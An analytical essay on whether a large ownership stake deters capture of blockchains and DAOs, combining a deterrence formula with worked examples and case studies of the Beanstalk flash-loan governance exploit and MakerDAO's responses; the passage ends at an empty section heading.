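# Does a large stake in a system deter its most powerful participant from capturing it?

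## The argument that an attacker would harm its own stake

In some systems, whoever owns the most has control. A shareholder with most of a company's shares can choose its directors, and someone with most of the computing power behind a digital currency can decide which payments enter its records. They could use this power to take what belongs to everyone else. A common argument is that they won't, because they would be ruining something that is largely theirs.

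A *stake* is what a participant owns in a system, or expects to earn from it, where the value depends on how well the system does. *Capture* is using power over a system's rules or assets to take what belongs to others in it, whether or not the system survives. The *take* is the value the capturer gets from them.

The best-known version of the argument is in the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008), which proposed a digital currency that would work without banks. Many computers would jointly keep the currency's records, and the version with the most computing work behind it would count as the true one. The design is safe as long as honest participants have most of the computing power. A greedy attacker with more power than all the honest participants together could either take back payments it had already made or use the same machines to earn new coins. Nakamoto thought the attacker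 "ought to find it more profitable to play by the rules", because doing so would earn it more new coins than everyone else combined, while cheating would undermine its own wealth.

In the three-sentence passage, Nakamoto claimed only that the incentive "may help encourage nodes to stay honest", a node being one of the participating computers. This is also an easy case, because an attacker has little to gain. Nakamoto pointed out that even an attacker with a majority cannot create coins from nothing or spend coins that belong to others, because the honest computers would reject such entries. The attacker can only take back money it recently spent. In later systems, a majority can gain a good deal more.

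### Blockchains, programs and tokens

A *blockchain* is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, with nobody in charge. *Trust at Scale*, by the economist Eric Budish (2024), starts from a shared public spreadsheet. Digital signatures would stop strangers from entering payments in Alice's name, but Alice could still spend the same money twice or delete a row. A blockchain groups transactions into blocks, each containing a digital fingerprint of the previous block, so any change to an old entry can be detected. Participants compete for the right to add the next block. In Bitcoin, these participants are called *miners*, and they compete with computing power, a method called *proof of work*. Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain, switched in 2022 to *proof of stake*, in which participants lock up coins as a deposit and vote in proportion to the deposit's size.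 Both methods settle disputes by some kind of majority, so a participant with most of the computing power or most of the deposited coins can rewrite or block transactions, which is called a *majority attack*.

As Budish suggests, a blockchain can record not only payments such as "Alice sends Bob ten bitcoins" but any instruction that a computer can carry out. This makes possible *smart contracts*, which are programs on a blockchain that run as written when someone triggers them. Decentralised finance is the business of holding, lending and trading money through such programs.

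A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, is a body whose members control its funds and rules by voting, with software carrying out the decisions. Its shared assets are its *treasury*. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, cites an estimate of more than $30 billion for all DAO treasuries together. Because accounts are pseudonymous and one person can open thousands of them, DAOs attach votes to *governance tokens* rather than to people. Each token usually carries one vote, and anyone can buy and sell them. Holders who don't want to follow every decision can often lend their votes to a delegate while keeping their tokens.

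Token voting relies on Nakamoto's reasoning. The people with the most votes have the most money in the token, so they lose the most from a bad decision. *Price Exposure and Voting Power*, published by Tally, a company that makes software for DAOs, describes the capital that owners invest as "a form of bond against negative behavior", because anyone planning to misuse their votes has to count the loss on their tokens as a cost. Tally adds that this should work even where there are no courts and nobody knows the voters' real names.

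The Ethereum Foundation's *Slasher* (2014), an early design for proof of stake, applies the same idea to coins. A miner with many coins will want to oppose attacks to protect the coins' value. Among small miners, security may fail, because defending the network is a public good that each can leave to the others. By this reasoning, concentrated ownership would seem to make a system safer, which is odd, since it also makes capture possible. An attacker has more to gain in a DAO than in Bitcoin, because a majority of the votes can spend the treasury.

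### One proposal from submission to execution

Suppose a member of Uniswap, a DAO that governs a large token exchange, wants the treasury to pay a team of programmers. The member would normally start with a discussion and a "temperature check", a five-day preliminary vote. Feichtinger and colleagues note that in many DAOs such steps are social conventions, and only the vote on the blockchain is required.

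For that vote, the member writes a proposal that contains the code for the payment. Uniswap tells its members that this code runs if the proposal passes. Under Uniswap's *Governance Process*, to submit the proposal the member needs the votes of one million UNI, the DAO's token, or the help of a delegate who has them, and a two-day delay follows. DAOs of this kind then take a *snapshot*, a record of everyone's token balances or delegated votes at a fixed moment, and count votes by that record, whatever people buy or sell later.

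Voting lasts seven days. To pass, the proposal needs more votes for than against and must reach the *quorum*, the minimum number of votes that makes a result valid. Uniswap's quorum is 40 million UNI in favour. A *timelock*, a compulsory delay between the passing of a proposal and its execution, then lasts two days at Uniswap. OpenZeppelin, which publishes governance code that other projects reuse, says this delay lets members look at the coming change and leave if they dislike it. After that, anyone can trigger the proposal's code, and the programmers get their money about eleven days after the member submitted the proposal.

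No official has to judge whether the payment is sensible at any point in this sequence. If the code had sent the treasury to the member's own account, the same steps would have carried it out, as long as the proposal got enough votes. Some DAOs do add a human check, such as a committee that screens proposals or a trusted party that executes them by hand.

### Prices, and bets on them

Programs on a blockchain cannot directly read prices from outside it, so they rely on an *oracle*, a feed that copies prices from exchanges onto the blockchain. They act on whatever price the oracle reports. A lending program, for instance, uses that price to calculate how much a customer may borrow against deposited tokens. If someone pushes the reported price up, the customer can borrow more than the tokens are worth.

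A *short position* gains when a price falls. Traditionally, a trader takes one by borrowing a token, selling it, and later buying it back to return to the lender. A trader who sells at $10 and buys back at $4 keeps $6, less the cost of borrowing.

A *perpetual future* is a contract that follows the price of a token and has no expiry date. One side gains when the price rises and the other when it falls, and regular payments between them keep the contract's price close to the token's. The contract carries no votes, and neither side needs to own the token. But a person who buys a thousand tokens and also takes the side that gains when the price falls, on a contract for a thousand tokens, has a thousand votes and almost nothing to gain or lose when the price changes. The contract is then a *hedge*, a position that offsets the loss on something one owns.

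### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument that a large stake deters capture needs five premises:

1. Whoever can capture the system holds a large stake in it.
2. The stake is worth more than the take.
3. The holder cannot shed the risk before the loss arrives.
4. Capture destroys the stake's value.
5. The holder decides by that value.

If all five are true, the holder would lose more than it gained by capturing the system, and it will refrain for that reason. If any of them is false, the holder may still refrain out of conscience or fear of prison, but its stake would not be the reason.

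Premise 1 seems to hold wherever votes are attached to tokens, except in the case of delegates. Feichtinger and colleagues observe that a few delegates often control large numbers of votes without owning the corresponding tokens, so a fall in the price hardly affects them. They would lose their reputation and the income that depends on it, and they might face criminal charges, but these deterrents differ from the one token voting is supposed to provide. Votes can also come from borrowed tokens, as in the 2022 attack on the DAO Beanstalk. The link between power and ownership of the currency is even weaker in Bitcoin, because a miner's power comes from machines and a miner need not keep any coins. Budish points out that mining machines lose their value if the currency collapses, unless they have other uses.

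The comparison in premise 2 can change even if nobody acts. A governance token may lose most of its price in a bad year while the dollars in the treasury keep their value. Premise 2 also depends on premise 4, because if capture destroys only part of the stake, only that part offsets what the attacker takes.

Premise 3 is about *exposure*, the amount a participant would lose if the system's value fell to zero, after counting hedges and debts. A participant with a fully hedged $50 million stake has almost no exposure. The forum post *Votes as buy orders* describes an attacker who buys many tokens and shorts the same amount. It attributes the problem to token voting holding voters accountable only collectively, through the token's price. A fall in price hurts those who voted against the attack as much as those who voted for it, while anyone who has hedged against the fall avoids the loss.

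Vote snapshots give an attacker another way to avoid a loss on its stake. Compound, a lending DAO, counts the votes that an address held at the start of a proposal. A voter can therefore sell the tokens once voting begins and still cast the votes. In some DAOs the proposer has less freedom, because anyone may cancel a proposal whose author no longer holds enough tokens to submit one.

Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, turn this weakness into a general objection. Their attacker joins a system, gains the power to break it, and quietly builds up a short position on another market that will survive the damage. When the attacker breaks the system, they lose money inside it, which a designer who assumed rational participants had ruled out, but the short position gives them a profit overall. Premise 5 therefore needs care too, because "that value"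 has to mean everything the holder stands to gain or lose, inside and outside the system.

Ford and Böhme limit their objection to systems that anyone can join under a false name, and to cases where someone outside can raise money on the scale of the system's own value. Where participants are known and a court can reach them, the prospect of damages or jail may deter an attack that the stake would not. They also call their argument a rough sketch, though it requires only a system that depends on people not doing a certain thing and a market on which to bet that someone will.

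### Theft, destruction and takeover

People use "attack" for three different acts, and premise 4, that capture destroys the stake's value, means something different for each. *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries* (Kroll, Davey and Felten, 2013) discusses all three as acts by a cartel of miners with a majority of the computing power.

The attack Nakamoto had in mind was theft. The cartel pays for goods, receives them, and then switches the record to a version in which the coins went elsewhere. Kroll and colleagues doubted that this would be profitable. Sellers who feared a reversal would stop accepting the currency, its value would drop, and the cartel would have to keep outspending the rest of the network. The damage to the currency is a side effect that the cartel would rather avoid, and a large stake gives it a reason to worry about that damage.

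The prospect of collapse doesn't deter an attacker whose purpose is to destroy the system. Kroll and colleagues call this a Goldfinger attack, after the film villain who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own gold will be worth more. They name three possible motives. A government may want to enforce its laws, a protest movement may object to the currency, and an investor may hold a large short position. Premise 4 is true in all of these cases, but the argument still fails. Premise 3 is false for the investor, and premise 5 is false for the government and the protesters, who care about something other than money. In 2013 Kroll and colleagues thought governments were the likeliest attackers, because nobody could yet build a short position in Bitcoin large enough to justify the cost. But Ford and Böhme noted six years later that markets for such bets mature as a system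 grows, so it becomes possible to bet heavily against a system at about the time it becomes worth sabotaging. Budish also objects to relying on collapse as a deterrent, because a currency that an attack would bring down is an attractive target for anyone who wants it to fail.

Joseph Bonneau's *Hostile Blockchain Takeovers* (2018) also deals with attackers who want to disrupt a system for reasons outside it, so it is mostly about destruction, despite the title. An ordinary takeover keeps the system running for the benefit of whoever seized it. Kroll and colleagues describe how a mining cartel could do this by announcing new rules that other miners would have to follow or lose their rewards, and by refusing to record the transactions of anyone it disliked.

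Something similar can happen in a DAO when a large holder, or *whale*, votes for spending or rules that favour itself. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a study in the journal *Management Science*, models the conflict between whales and small holders and finds that it harms a platform's value and growth. *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025) treats the same conflict as one that DAOs share with traditional firms and cannot avoid. But this harm need not ruin the platform. A whale may accept a somewhat lower token price if private gains more than make up for it, and then premise 4 fails, however large the stake. Nakamoto considers a greedy attacker who can only steal or mine honestly, not one who keeps the currency sound while deciding who may use it and on what terms.

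## The condition under which a stake deters capture

A whale that profits from its votes may accept a lower token price, but its limit depends on how much it owns, how much it takes and how far the price falls.

Suppose a participant owns a share s of a system whose ownership claims, such as tokens, are worth V in total. The participant's stake is then worth sV. Capturing the system gives the participant a take of G but reduces the value of the claims by a fraction d. If d is 50%, the participant's stake loses half its value.

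A hedge offsets some of that loss. Let h be the value of the tokens the hedge covers. A short position on $20 million worth of tokens gains $10 million if the price halves, so the hedge gains d × h and the net loss is d(sV − h). The participant's exposure is sV − h. A loan secured only by the tokens has a similar effect, though not in proportion to the fall in price, because a borrower whose tokens have become nearly worthless can hand them to the lender instead of repaying.

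Capture also has a direct cost, C, such as fees and programmers' time, and an expected penalty, F, which is the probability of a punishment multiplied by its size. Capture pays when

G > d(sV − h) + C + F

This condition is a simplification for comparing cases, not an established result, but economists have long used its parts. The penalty term follows Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Becker put a money value on prison by adding the earnings a prisoner loses to the value the prisoner places on freedom. The same sentence therefore costs more for someone who could have earned more outside.

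### An invented example

In a hypothetical lending program, the tokens are worth $100 million in total, and someone with enough votes could take $20 million from depositors who own no tokens. The theft would halve the token price. This example leaves out hedges, costs and penalties for now.

If capturing the system yields $20 million but halves the value of the tokens, a holder with 40% of the tokens, worth $40 million, breaks even. A holder with 50% would lose $25 million and so has a reason to refrain. A holder with 30% would lose $15 million and come out $5 million ahead, even though that holder's stake is worth one and a half times the take.

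A $20 million hedge raises the break-even stake to 60%. At that stake, the holder has $60 million in tokens but only $40 million of exposure.

If the theft lowers the price by only 10%, no stake is large enough to deter it. Even someone who owned every token would lose $10 million and gain $20 million. In this example, a stake can deter the theft only if the price falls by at least 20%. A thief who keeps the business running and the customers mostly calm is therefore harder to deter, because the price falls less.

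A large holder can also profit from a fall in the token's price by shorting it. Someone who owns 10% of the tokens and has shorted $30 million worth loses $5 million on the tokens if the price halves, but makes $15 million on the short position. Like the attacker Ford and Böhme describe, this holder would profit from wrecking the system even if there were nothing to steal. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a study of democracy in DAOs, raises the same possibility for token votes.

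Shareholders of ordinary companies can put themselves in the same position. In *The New Vote Buying*, Hu and Black (2006) use the term *empty voting* for having more votes than economic ownership. In one of their cases, the hedge fund Perry owned seven million shares of King Pharmaceuticals when another drug company, Mylan, agreed to buy King at a high price. To help the deal through, Perry bought 9.9% of Mylan and became its largest shareholder. It fully hedged those shares, so it had nothing to lose if Mylan's price fell, and the more Mylan overpaid for King, the more Perry would gain on its King shares.

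### Adding a deposit

If the stake is too small to deter capture, a system's designers can raise F. *Economic DAO Governance* (2024) proposes that whoever controls a DAO should post deposits, including a fixed sum that they forfeit if the token ends up below its starting price. In the example with a 10% fall, a holder with 40% of the tokens loses $4 million and gains $20 million, so a penalty of more than $16 million would deter them if it were certain to be imposed. The fixed penalty doesn't shrink when the damage is small, unlike the loss on a stake.

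The stake deters the controller from taking depositors' money only if doing so lowers the token price, because otherwise the controller faces no penalty. The price can also fall for reasons unrelated to the controller, and the proposal adjusts the deposits in advance to allow for this.

Proof of stake also relies on a deposit. In *A Memo on the Proof-of-Stake Mechanism*, Gui, Hortaçsu and Tudón (2018) adapted Budish's equations for Bitcoin and argued that an attacker who can lose its locked coins faces a large "stock" cost, while an attacker under proof of work faces a smaller "flow" cost.

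To deter capture, a deposit has to grow with the amount that can be taken. In the prototype of *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing AI agents that do paid work, deposits deter cheating only if the cheater expects to make less than about ten cents. For real use, the design's formulas make the deposit grow with the value of the job.

### When the taker already owns part of the take

The depositors in the example owned no tokens, so every dollar came from someone else. A DAO's treasury is different because the token holders own it together. A holder with 30% of the tokens already owns, in effect, 30% of the treasury, and gains only the other 70% by stealing it. If the treasury is worth T, the take is

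G = (1 − s)T

A holder with all the tokens has nothing to take from anyone else. V now has to exclude the treasury, because G already includes the loss of the treasury.

Suppose the treasury has $20 million and the rest of the system is worth $100 million. If the theft halves the value of the rest, the break-even stake is about 29%, compared with 40% when the money belonged to depositors. If the rest loses only 10%, the break-even stake is about 67%, whereas no stake was large enough to protect the depositors. A large stake is therefore a better deterrent to stealing a treasury than to stealing customers' money. Hedging weakens this deterrent more than the formula predicts, because a short position also gains when the loss of the treasury lowers the price.

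Whether a stake deters capture also depends on what the treasury holds. Many DAOs hold a lot of their own tokens, and Feichtinger and colleagues exclude these when judging whether an attack would be profitable, because the tokens' price would probably fall. Other assets would keep their value. According to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a study of DAO voting rules, attackers typically profit outside the governance system, by draining a treasury or manipulating a price feed. Its model therefore makes no assumption about how much attackers care about the token's price.

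The (1 − s) term resembles a well-known result in the economics of companies. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) compare a manager who owns a whole firm with one who has sold some of the shares. When the firm spends a dollar on a nicer office, the sole owner is a dollar poorer, but a manager with 95% of the shares is only 95 cents poorer. That manager will spend the firm's dollar on something worth 96 cents to them. The smaller the manager's share, the more of the firm's money they spend on perks. The outside shareholders in this model have no votes, so the manager is reasonably comparable to a majority token holder.

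Perks have a natural limit because the tenth improvement to an office is worth less than the first. In a footnote, Jensen and Meckling set aside the case of a manager who can simply steal cash, where only the commission of the fence who resells the goods reduces the value of each stolen dollar. A treasury full of tradable tokens is much closer to this case. If a holder with 60% of the votes can sell stolen assets for 80% of their value, it nets 20 cents on each dollar it takes. It has no reason to stop before the treasury is empty unless the damage to the rest of the system outweighs this gain.

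Jensen and Meckling also show that the original owner bears the cost of the perks at the time of the sale, because buyers who foresee them will offer less for the shares. This gives the owner a reason to accept limits before selling, but after the sale the temptation to take perks is as strong as before.

### Two models of stablecoins

The published work most similar to the formula is about *stablecoins*, tokens designed to keep a steady price, usually one dollar. In the type it studies, users lock up other assets as collateral and issue stablecoins against them. Holders of a separate governance token earn fees and can change the stablecoin's program, including the part that protects the collateral.

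*Stablecoins 2.0* (2020) treats an attack as profitable when the stolen collateral is worth more than the attackers' governance tokens plus an outside penalty, such as legal trouble or a ruined reputation. Under the model's assumptions, everyone abandons the system after an attack, so the tokens become worthless. In the terms above, d is 100% and there is no hedge, which are the formula's most favourable conditions for deterrence.

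Even so, deterrence looks weak. According to the paper, holders of 10% of the tokens in Maker, a large stablecoin system, could at one time have taken all the collateral. Without an outside cost, their tokens would deter them only if all the governance tokens together were worth at least ten times the collateral. Fees are unlikely to support such a price, since users would have to pay interest of around 100% for one year's fees just to equal the collateral. The paper concludes that security depends on the prospect of future growth and on the outside cost, and that a large outside cost means relying on some central authority.

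In *Decentralized Governance of Stablecoins with Closed Form Valuation*, Huo, Klages-Mundt and colleagues (2021) use the same comparison but value the tokens by the fees they will bring in over time. The outside cost may be close to zero when attackers can hide behind pseudonyms, while models of traditional finance assume it is so high that an attack is never profitable. One remedy they suggest is to have governors with known identities and legal duties, like trustees, though they admit this conflicts with the ideals of decentralised finance.

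### Repeated dealings

A stake can be an income, such as a delegate's salary or a supplier's profits, as well as something the participant can sell. Whether an income deters capture depends on what happens to it after capture.

Suppose the participant earns y per period under the rules and would earn y′ per period after capture. The discount factor, k, is the value today of a dollar due one period from now. If a period is a year and k is 0.9, a dollar due next year is worth 90 cents today, a dollar due the year after is worth 81 cents, and a dollar every year forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − k), or $10. A participant who doubts that the system will last should use a lower k.

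Keeping to the rules is worth y/(1 − k). Capture brings in G now, instead of this period's y, and then y′ from the next period on. The participant holds off when

y/(1 − k) ≥ G + k y′/(1 − k)

G here means everything the participant receives in the period of capture, after costs.

If k is 0.9 and capture yields $15 million immediately, a participant who earns $2 million a year has an income worth $20 million, so capture isn't worthwhile if it would end that income. Another participant earns $10 million a year, worth $100 million, but would still earn $9.5 million a year after capture. Capture is worth $100.5 million to this participant, $15 million now and $85.5 million later, so it captures the system even though its income is five times the first participant's.

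Rearranging the condition shows why:

k(y − y′)/(1 − k) ≥ G − y

The right side is the extra money from capture in the first period, and the left side is the income lost afterwards. If y′ equals y, the left side is zero, however large y is. The size of the income affects only what the participant gives up in the first period.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, found the same thing for firms that promise high quality. They assumed that customers tell each other everything, so a firm caught cheating once never sells a high-quality product again. Under perfect competition, the firm cheats anyway, because the price only just covers the cost of production, including what the owners could earn elsewhere, and the firm loses nothing when its customers leave. It stays honest only if the price is high enough to make the lost future profits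 worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. A higher price also increases that gain, but they show that honesty is still more profitable at a high enough price, provided a cheating firm can't expand its sales enormously.

Governments can use wages in a similar way. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) models a government that sets an official's pay over two periods so that the prospect of getting caught outweighs a bribe. This is expensive, but the government can recover the cost by charging officials a fee to take the job.

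The formula takes y′ as given, but y′ depends on what other people do after the capture. Ray's (2006) lecture notes *Repeated Games* include a game in which two players each get 2 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. If one defection ends cooperation for good, a player compares 2/(1 − k) from cooperating with 3 + k/(1 − k) from defecting, and cooperates when k is at least one half. This is the condition above with y = 2, G = 3 and y′ = 1.

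The threat works in Ray's game because it is credible. Once cooperation has ended, defecting is each player's best reply. Users' threat to leave a captured system may not be credible. If leaving would be worse for them than staying, they will probably stay, whatever they threatened beforehand, and y′ will be close to y. The threat also works only if the game has no known last round. If the players know which round is last, both defect in it because there is no later cooperation to lose. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

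### The five premises as terms

Four of the five premises correspond to terms in the one-shot formula.

| Premise | In the formula | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whoever can capture the system holds a large stake in it | s is large | Delegates and borrowers have votes but own few tokens |
| 2. The stake is worth more than the take | sV is greater than G | The treasury or deposits outgrow the tokens |
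| 3. The holder cannot shed the risk before the loss arrives | h is zero, and s stays the same until the price falls | The holder hedges, or sells after the snapshot |
| 4. Capture destroys the stake's value | d is 100% | The system keeps running under its new master |
| 5. The holder decides by that value | No term; the holder acts on the comparison | The holder wants something other than money |

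If all five premises are true, the right side of the formula is at least sV, which is more than G, so capture isn't worthwhile. None of the premises concern C or F because these can deter even someone with no stake in the system.

The formula requires less than the premises do, since a stake can deter capture without losing all its value. In the first example, a holder with 50% of the tokens refrains even though capture would destroy only half the stake. But the size of the stake alone can overstate the deterrent, because the formula multiplies its terms and shortfalls compound. A holder with half the tokens, half of them hedged, in a system that would lose half its value, has only an eighth of V at risk.

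Some DAOs try to make premise 3 true by design. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes DAOs that require voters to lock up their tokens for a time, so nobody can buy votes, use them and sell straight away. This keeps s from falling before the loss occurs. It doesn't limit h, because a voter with locked tokens can still take a short position elsewhere.

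### Uncertainty, failure and groups

Nobody knows d in advance. Suppose a holder with 40% of the tokens in the first example thinks the price is equally likely to fall by 10% or by 90%. The average fall is 50%, so by the formula the holder breaks even. But it would actually either gain or lose $16 million, and whether that gamble is attractive depends on the holder's taste for risk. Crime rates seem to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, which, on Becker's analysis, suggests that offenders on balance like risk.

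Deterrence also depends on how much damage the holder expects capture to do, and the holder can be wrong. Someone with half the tokens who expects the price to fall 30% will think that capture costs $15 million and brings in $20 million. If the price instead halves, the holder loses $5 million overall, but the depositors have still lost their money.

The formula also assumes that capture succeeds. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) counts ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to take over a DAO, and five of them failed. In all five, a trusted party could veto proposals or refuse to certify them. The attack on Yuan Finance, however, succeeded even though someone had the power to cancel it.

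If an attempt succeeds with probability q, and a failed one does no damage to the token, the condition becomes

q(G − d(sV − h)) > C + F

When C and F are zero, q does not affect the decision, because an attacker who loses nothing by failing should try even when success is unlikely, and try again after failing. A veto therefore deters best when attempts are expensive or lead to punishment. With an even chance of failure, each dollar of cost or penalty deters as much as two dollars would if success were certain.

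The condition is harder to apply to a group than to a single participant. In *Stablecoins 2.0*, the attackers are the token holders least deterred by factors outside the system, such as scruples or fear of the law, so the average holder's reluctance offers little protection if a small group has enough votes. Members of a group can also differ in how much they own and how much of it they have hedged, and those with the least to lose have the most reason to join an attack.

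Stakes split among a group can also deter capture less than the same total stake held by one owner. Suppose that in the first example twelve people each own 5% of the tokens, and any ten of them have enough votes to take the $20 million. A single owner with ten such holdings would refrain, because they would lose $25 million. But one of the twelve who expects ten others to go ahead will lose $2.5 million whether or not they join, and joining brings a share of the $20 million.

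## Voting with borrowed tokens and the Beanstalk exploit

Token voting is supposed to make premise 1 true, that whoever can capture a system holds a large stake in it. But the software usually checks only who has the tokens when it counts the votes, and people can have tokens without losing anything if the price falls.

### How a flash loan works

Lending programs on a blockchain normally require collateral, because a pseudonymous borrower could disappear. A flash loan requires none, because it is made and repaid within one Ethereum transaction. A transaction can contain many steps, and if a required step fails, the network cancels all of them. Gudgeon, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *The Decentralized Financial Crisis*, describe a borrower's program that takes the loan, uses the money and repays it with any fee. If the program can't repay, the network treats the loan as if it had never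 happened.

The lender therefore can't lose money to a borrower who fails to repay. It can lend its whole pool without checking who the borrower is or what the money is for. When Gudgeon and colleagues wrote, the lending program Aave charged 0.09% for a flash loan, and its competitor dYdX charged almost nothing.

Someone who votes with a flash loan holds the tokens for only part of one transaction and returns them before the vote can affect the price. In the deterrence condition, their share s is therefore large when the program counts the votes but close to zero when the price falls.

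### The attack on Beanstalk

Beanstalk was a stablecoin program on Ethereum that tried to keep its token, the Bean, at one dollar through credit and incentives, without collateral. Users could deposit Beans or shares in certain trading pools, which hold tokens for people to trade against, in a store called the Silo. In return they got Stalk, which gave them votes they could use immediately.

An ordinary Beanstalk proposal took effect only after voting closed. As gmhacker.eth points out in *Hack Analysis*, this made it safe from flash loans, because nobody could vote for a proposal and carry it out in the same transaction. But Beanstalk also had an emergencyCommit function for urgent changes, which carried out a proposal while voting was still open if at least 24 hours had passed since its submission and two thirds of the votes were in favour.

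A user needed 0.1% of all Stalk to submit a proposal. On a public Beanstalk call on the day of the attack, the founders said the attacker had qualified by depositing about 212,000 Beans, worth about $212,000. The attacker put in no other substantial sum of their own.

On 16 April 2022 the attacker submitted two Beanstalk Improvement Proposals, BIP-18 and BIP-19. BIP-18 would transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker, while BIP-19 would send $250,000 to Ukraine's donation address. According to Rekt's *Beanstalk*, an article on a website that catalogues such attacks, the attacker labelled the donation "Bip18". The founders thought the same donation had been submitted twice. They found it odd, since no proposal had previously come from outside the project's development group, but they "didn't think much of it".

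A little over 24 hours later, the attacker did the rest in a single transaction. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, by a blockchain security company, lists the steps:

1. The attacker took flash loans of $1 billion in three dollar stablecoins from Aave, along with about 32 million Beans and 11.6 million of another stablecoin from two exchanges.
2. They put this money into trading pools and received pool shares.
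3. They deposited the shares in the Silo and voted for BIP-18, which then had more than 78% of the votes.
4. They called emergencyCommit, which found that the proposal was a day old and had the necessary two thirds. It carried out BIP-18 and sent the Silo's contents to the attacker.
5. They cashed in the pool shares, repaid the loans with fees, donated $250,000 to Ukraine and converted most of the rest into 24,830 ether, Ethereum's currency.

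Most of what the attacker withdrew was their own deposit. Of the 875 million shares they took from the biggest pool, they had just put in 795 million.

### What the attacker gained and risked

Reports of the attack give very different totals. Morris (2022), in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*, attributes that figure to the analytics company PeckShield. CertiK also puts the loss at $182 million. It puts the attacker's profit at $76 million, but also values the attacker's proceeds at $112 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the development team's official statement, says the attacker stole about $77 million.

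These figures count different things. The $76 million is the value of the ether. The $112 million adds 36 million Beans at a dollar each, but the attacker never sold those Beans, and the development team later destroyed them. The founders explained that the $182 million includes the value Beans had before the attack. The gap between $77 million and $182 million is about $105 million, close to the value of the roughly 108 million Beans in existence at a dollar each. Users therefore lost much more than the attacker gained, because the attack also made their Beans almost worthless.

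Premise 4, that capture destroys the stake's value, was very nearly true here. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reported that the Bean's price immediately fell 90%, and two days after the attack Morris put it at about 6.5 cents.

The take, G, was about $77 million. The attacker's stake was worth $212,000, with no known hedge, so a 90% fall cost them about $190,000. The direct cost, C, was about $1 million in loan fees, of which Aave received $900,000. In millions of dollars, the condition for capture to pay becomes

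77 > 0.2 + 1 + F

The stake term is about 0.25% of what the attacker took. Only an expected penalty, F, of about $76 million would have made the attack unprofitable. If the attacker thought they had a one in ten chance of being caught, the punishment would have had to be as bad for them as losing $760 million. The attacker sent the ether through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from.

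Even the loan fees were not really at risk. If the vote had failed, the attacker couldn't have repaid the loans, and the network would have cancelled both the loans and their fees. The attacker would have lost a transaction fee and perhaps some money on the deposited Beans.

A depositor who really owned two thirds of everything in Beanstalk would already have owned two thirds of the $77 million, so they could have taken only about $26 million from the others. They would also have owned about $70 million in Beans and lost $63 million of it when the price fell by 90%. By this rough estimate, a stake of that size would have deterred the attack, but Beanstalk's rules gave the same votes to someone who held the assets for only part of one transaction.

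The founders also said that nobody had done this earlier because the pools where Beans traded had been too small. To get two thirds of the votes, an attacker had to push an enormous sum through the pools, and in small pools this would have moved prices so much that the money bought too few votes. The pools grew quickly in the week before the attack as people put more money into Beanstalk, which made it possible to take control with borrowed money.

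### The warnings

The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million* reported that users had raised the problem before the attack. On 12 February, a user named Mr Mochi wrote in the project's chat that the rules did not seem to account for governance attacks using flash loans, and asked whether there would be an emergency group able to block attacks. An account belonging to the founders, who then used the joint pseudonym Publius, replied that such manipulation was "not a concern in any capacity" until Stalk was liquid (easy to buy and sell).

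Nobody could buy Stalk on an exchange, but anyone, including an attacker, received it immediately by depositing the right assets, which were easy to get.

On 12 April, five days before the attack, a viewer asked during a question-and-answer session why Beanstalk wasn't vulnerable to flash loans. One founder talked about protections against price manipulation and did not mention voting. On the call after the attack, a user asked the founders whether anyone had warned them. They talked about the two strange proposals and said they had believed the voting system was secure. They also said they had lost a lot of their own money, so they had a strong financial reason to take the warnings seriously.

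Beanstalk's written summary, which The Paypers quotes, said the attack was possible because the project had not used a "flash loan resistant measure" of support for the proposal.

### The earlier warning at MakerDAO

Two years before the Beanstalk exploit, Gudgeon and colleagues publicly described a similar attack on Maker, the stablecoin system whose governance token is MKR. MKR holders vote for a program that controls the system's collateral, and in early February 2020 a winning program took control immediately. About 50,000 MKR, then worth $27.5 million, was at times enough to win the vote and control about $470 million in collateral.

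In the attack they described, someone takes a flash loan in ether, buys the MKR, votes in their own program and uses it to seize the collateral, part of which repays the loan. The profit would have been $191 million, for about $15 in transaction fees and a small fee on the loan. But buying 50,000 MKR at once would have driven up the price, so the purchase would have taken about 379,000 ether, over three times the cost at the market price. The two main flash lenders had only about 97,000 between them. Aave's pool, however, was growing by 5% a day, and at that rate it would have been large enough in 66 days.

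Maker introduced a 24-hour delay between a vote and its effect two weeks after Gudgeon and colleagues first contacted it. The delay blocked the attack because the attacker needed the collateral to repay the loan within the same transaction. In March, OpenZeppelin (2020) suggested that governance could be the next target for people looking to profit from flash loans.

A delay doesn't stop a flash-loan vote if the voter can repay the loan without the proceeds of the vote. In October 2020, BProtocol, a startup whose product ran on top of Maker, needed a vote to get access to Maker's price feed. The Block's *MakerDAO issues warning after a flash loan is used* describes how BProtocol borrowed ether, used it as collateral to borrow MKR, voted with the MKR and returned it, all in one transaction. CoinDesk put the loan at 13,000 MKR, worth about $7 million. BProtocol's chief executive, Yaron Velner,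 said the proposal would probably have passed anyway.

MakerDAO's *Maker DsChief 1.2 Governance Security Update Requires MKR Holder Actions* (2020) describes the response. MakerDAO raised the delay, by then only 12 hours, to 72 hours so that holders would have more time to remove a harmful proposal. It then proposed a new voting program that kept MKR used for a vote locked until a later block. A flash loan must be repaid before then, so MKR borrowed through one could not be used to vote.

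### Ordinary token loans

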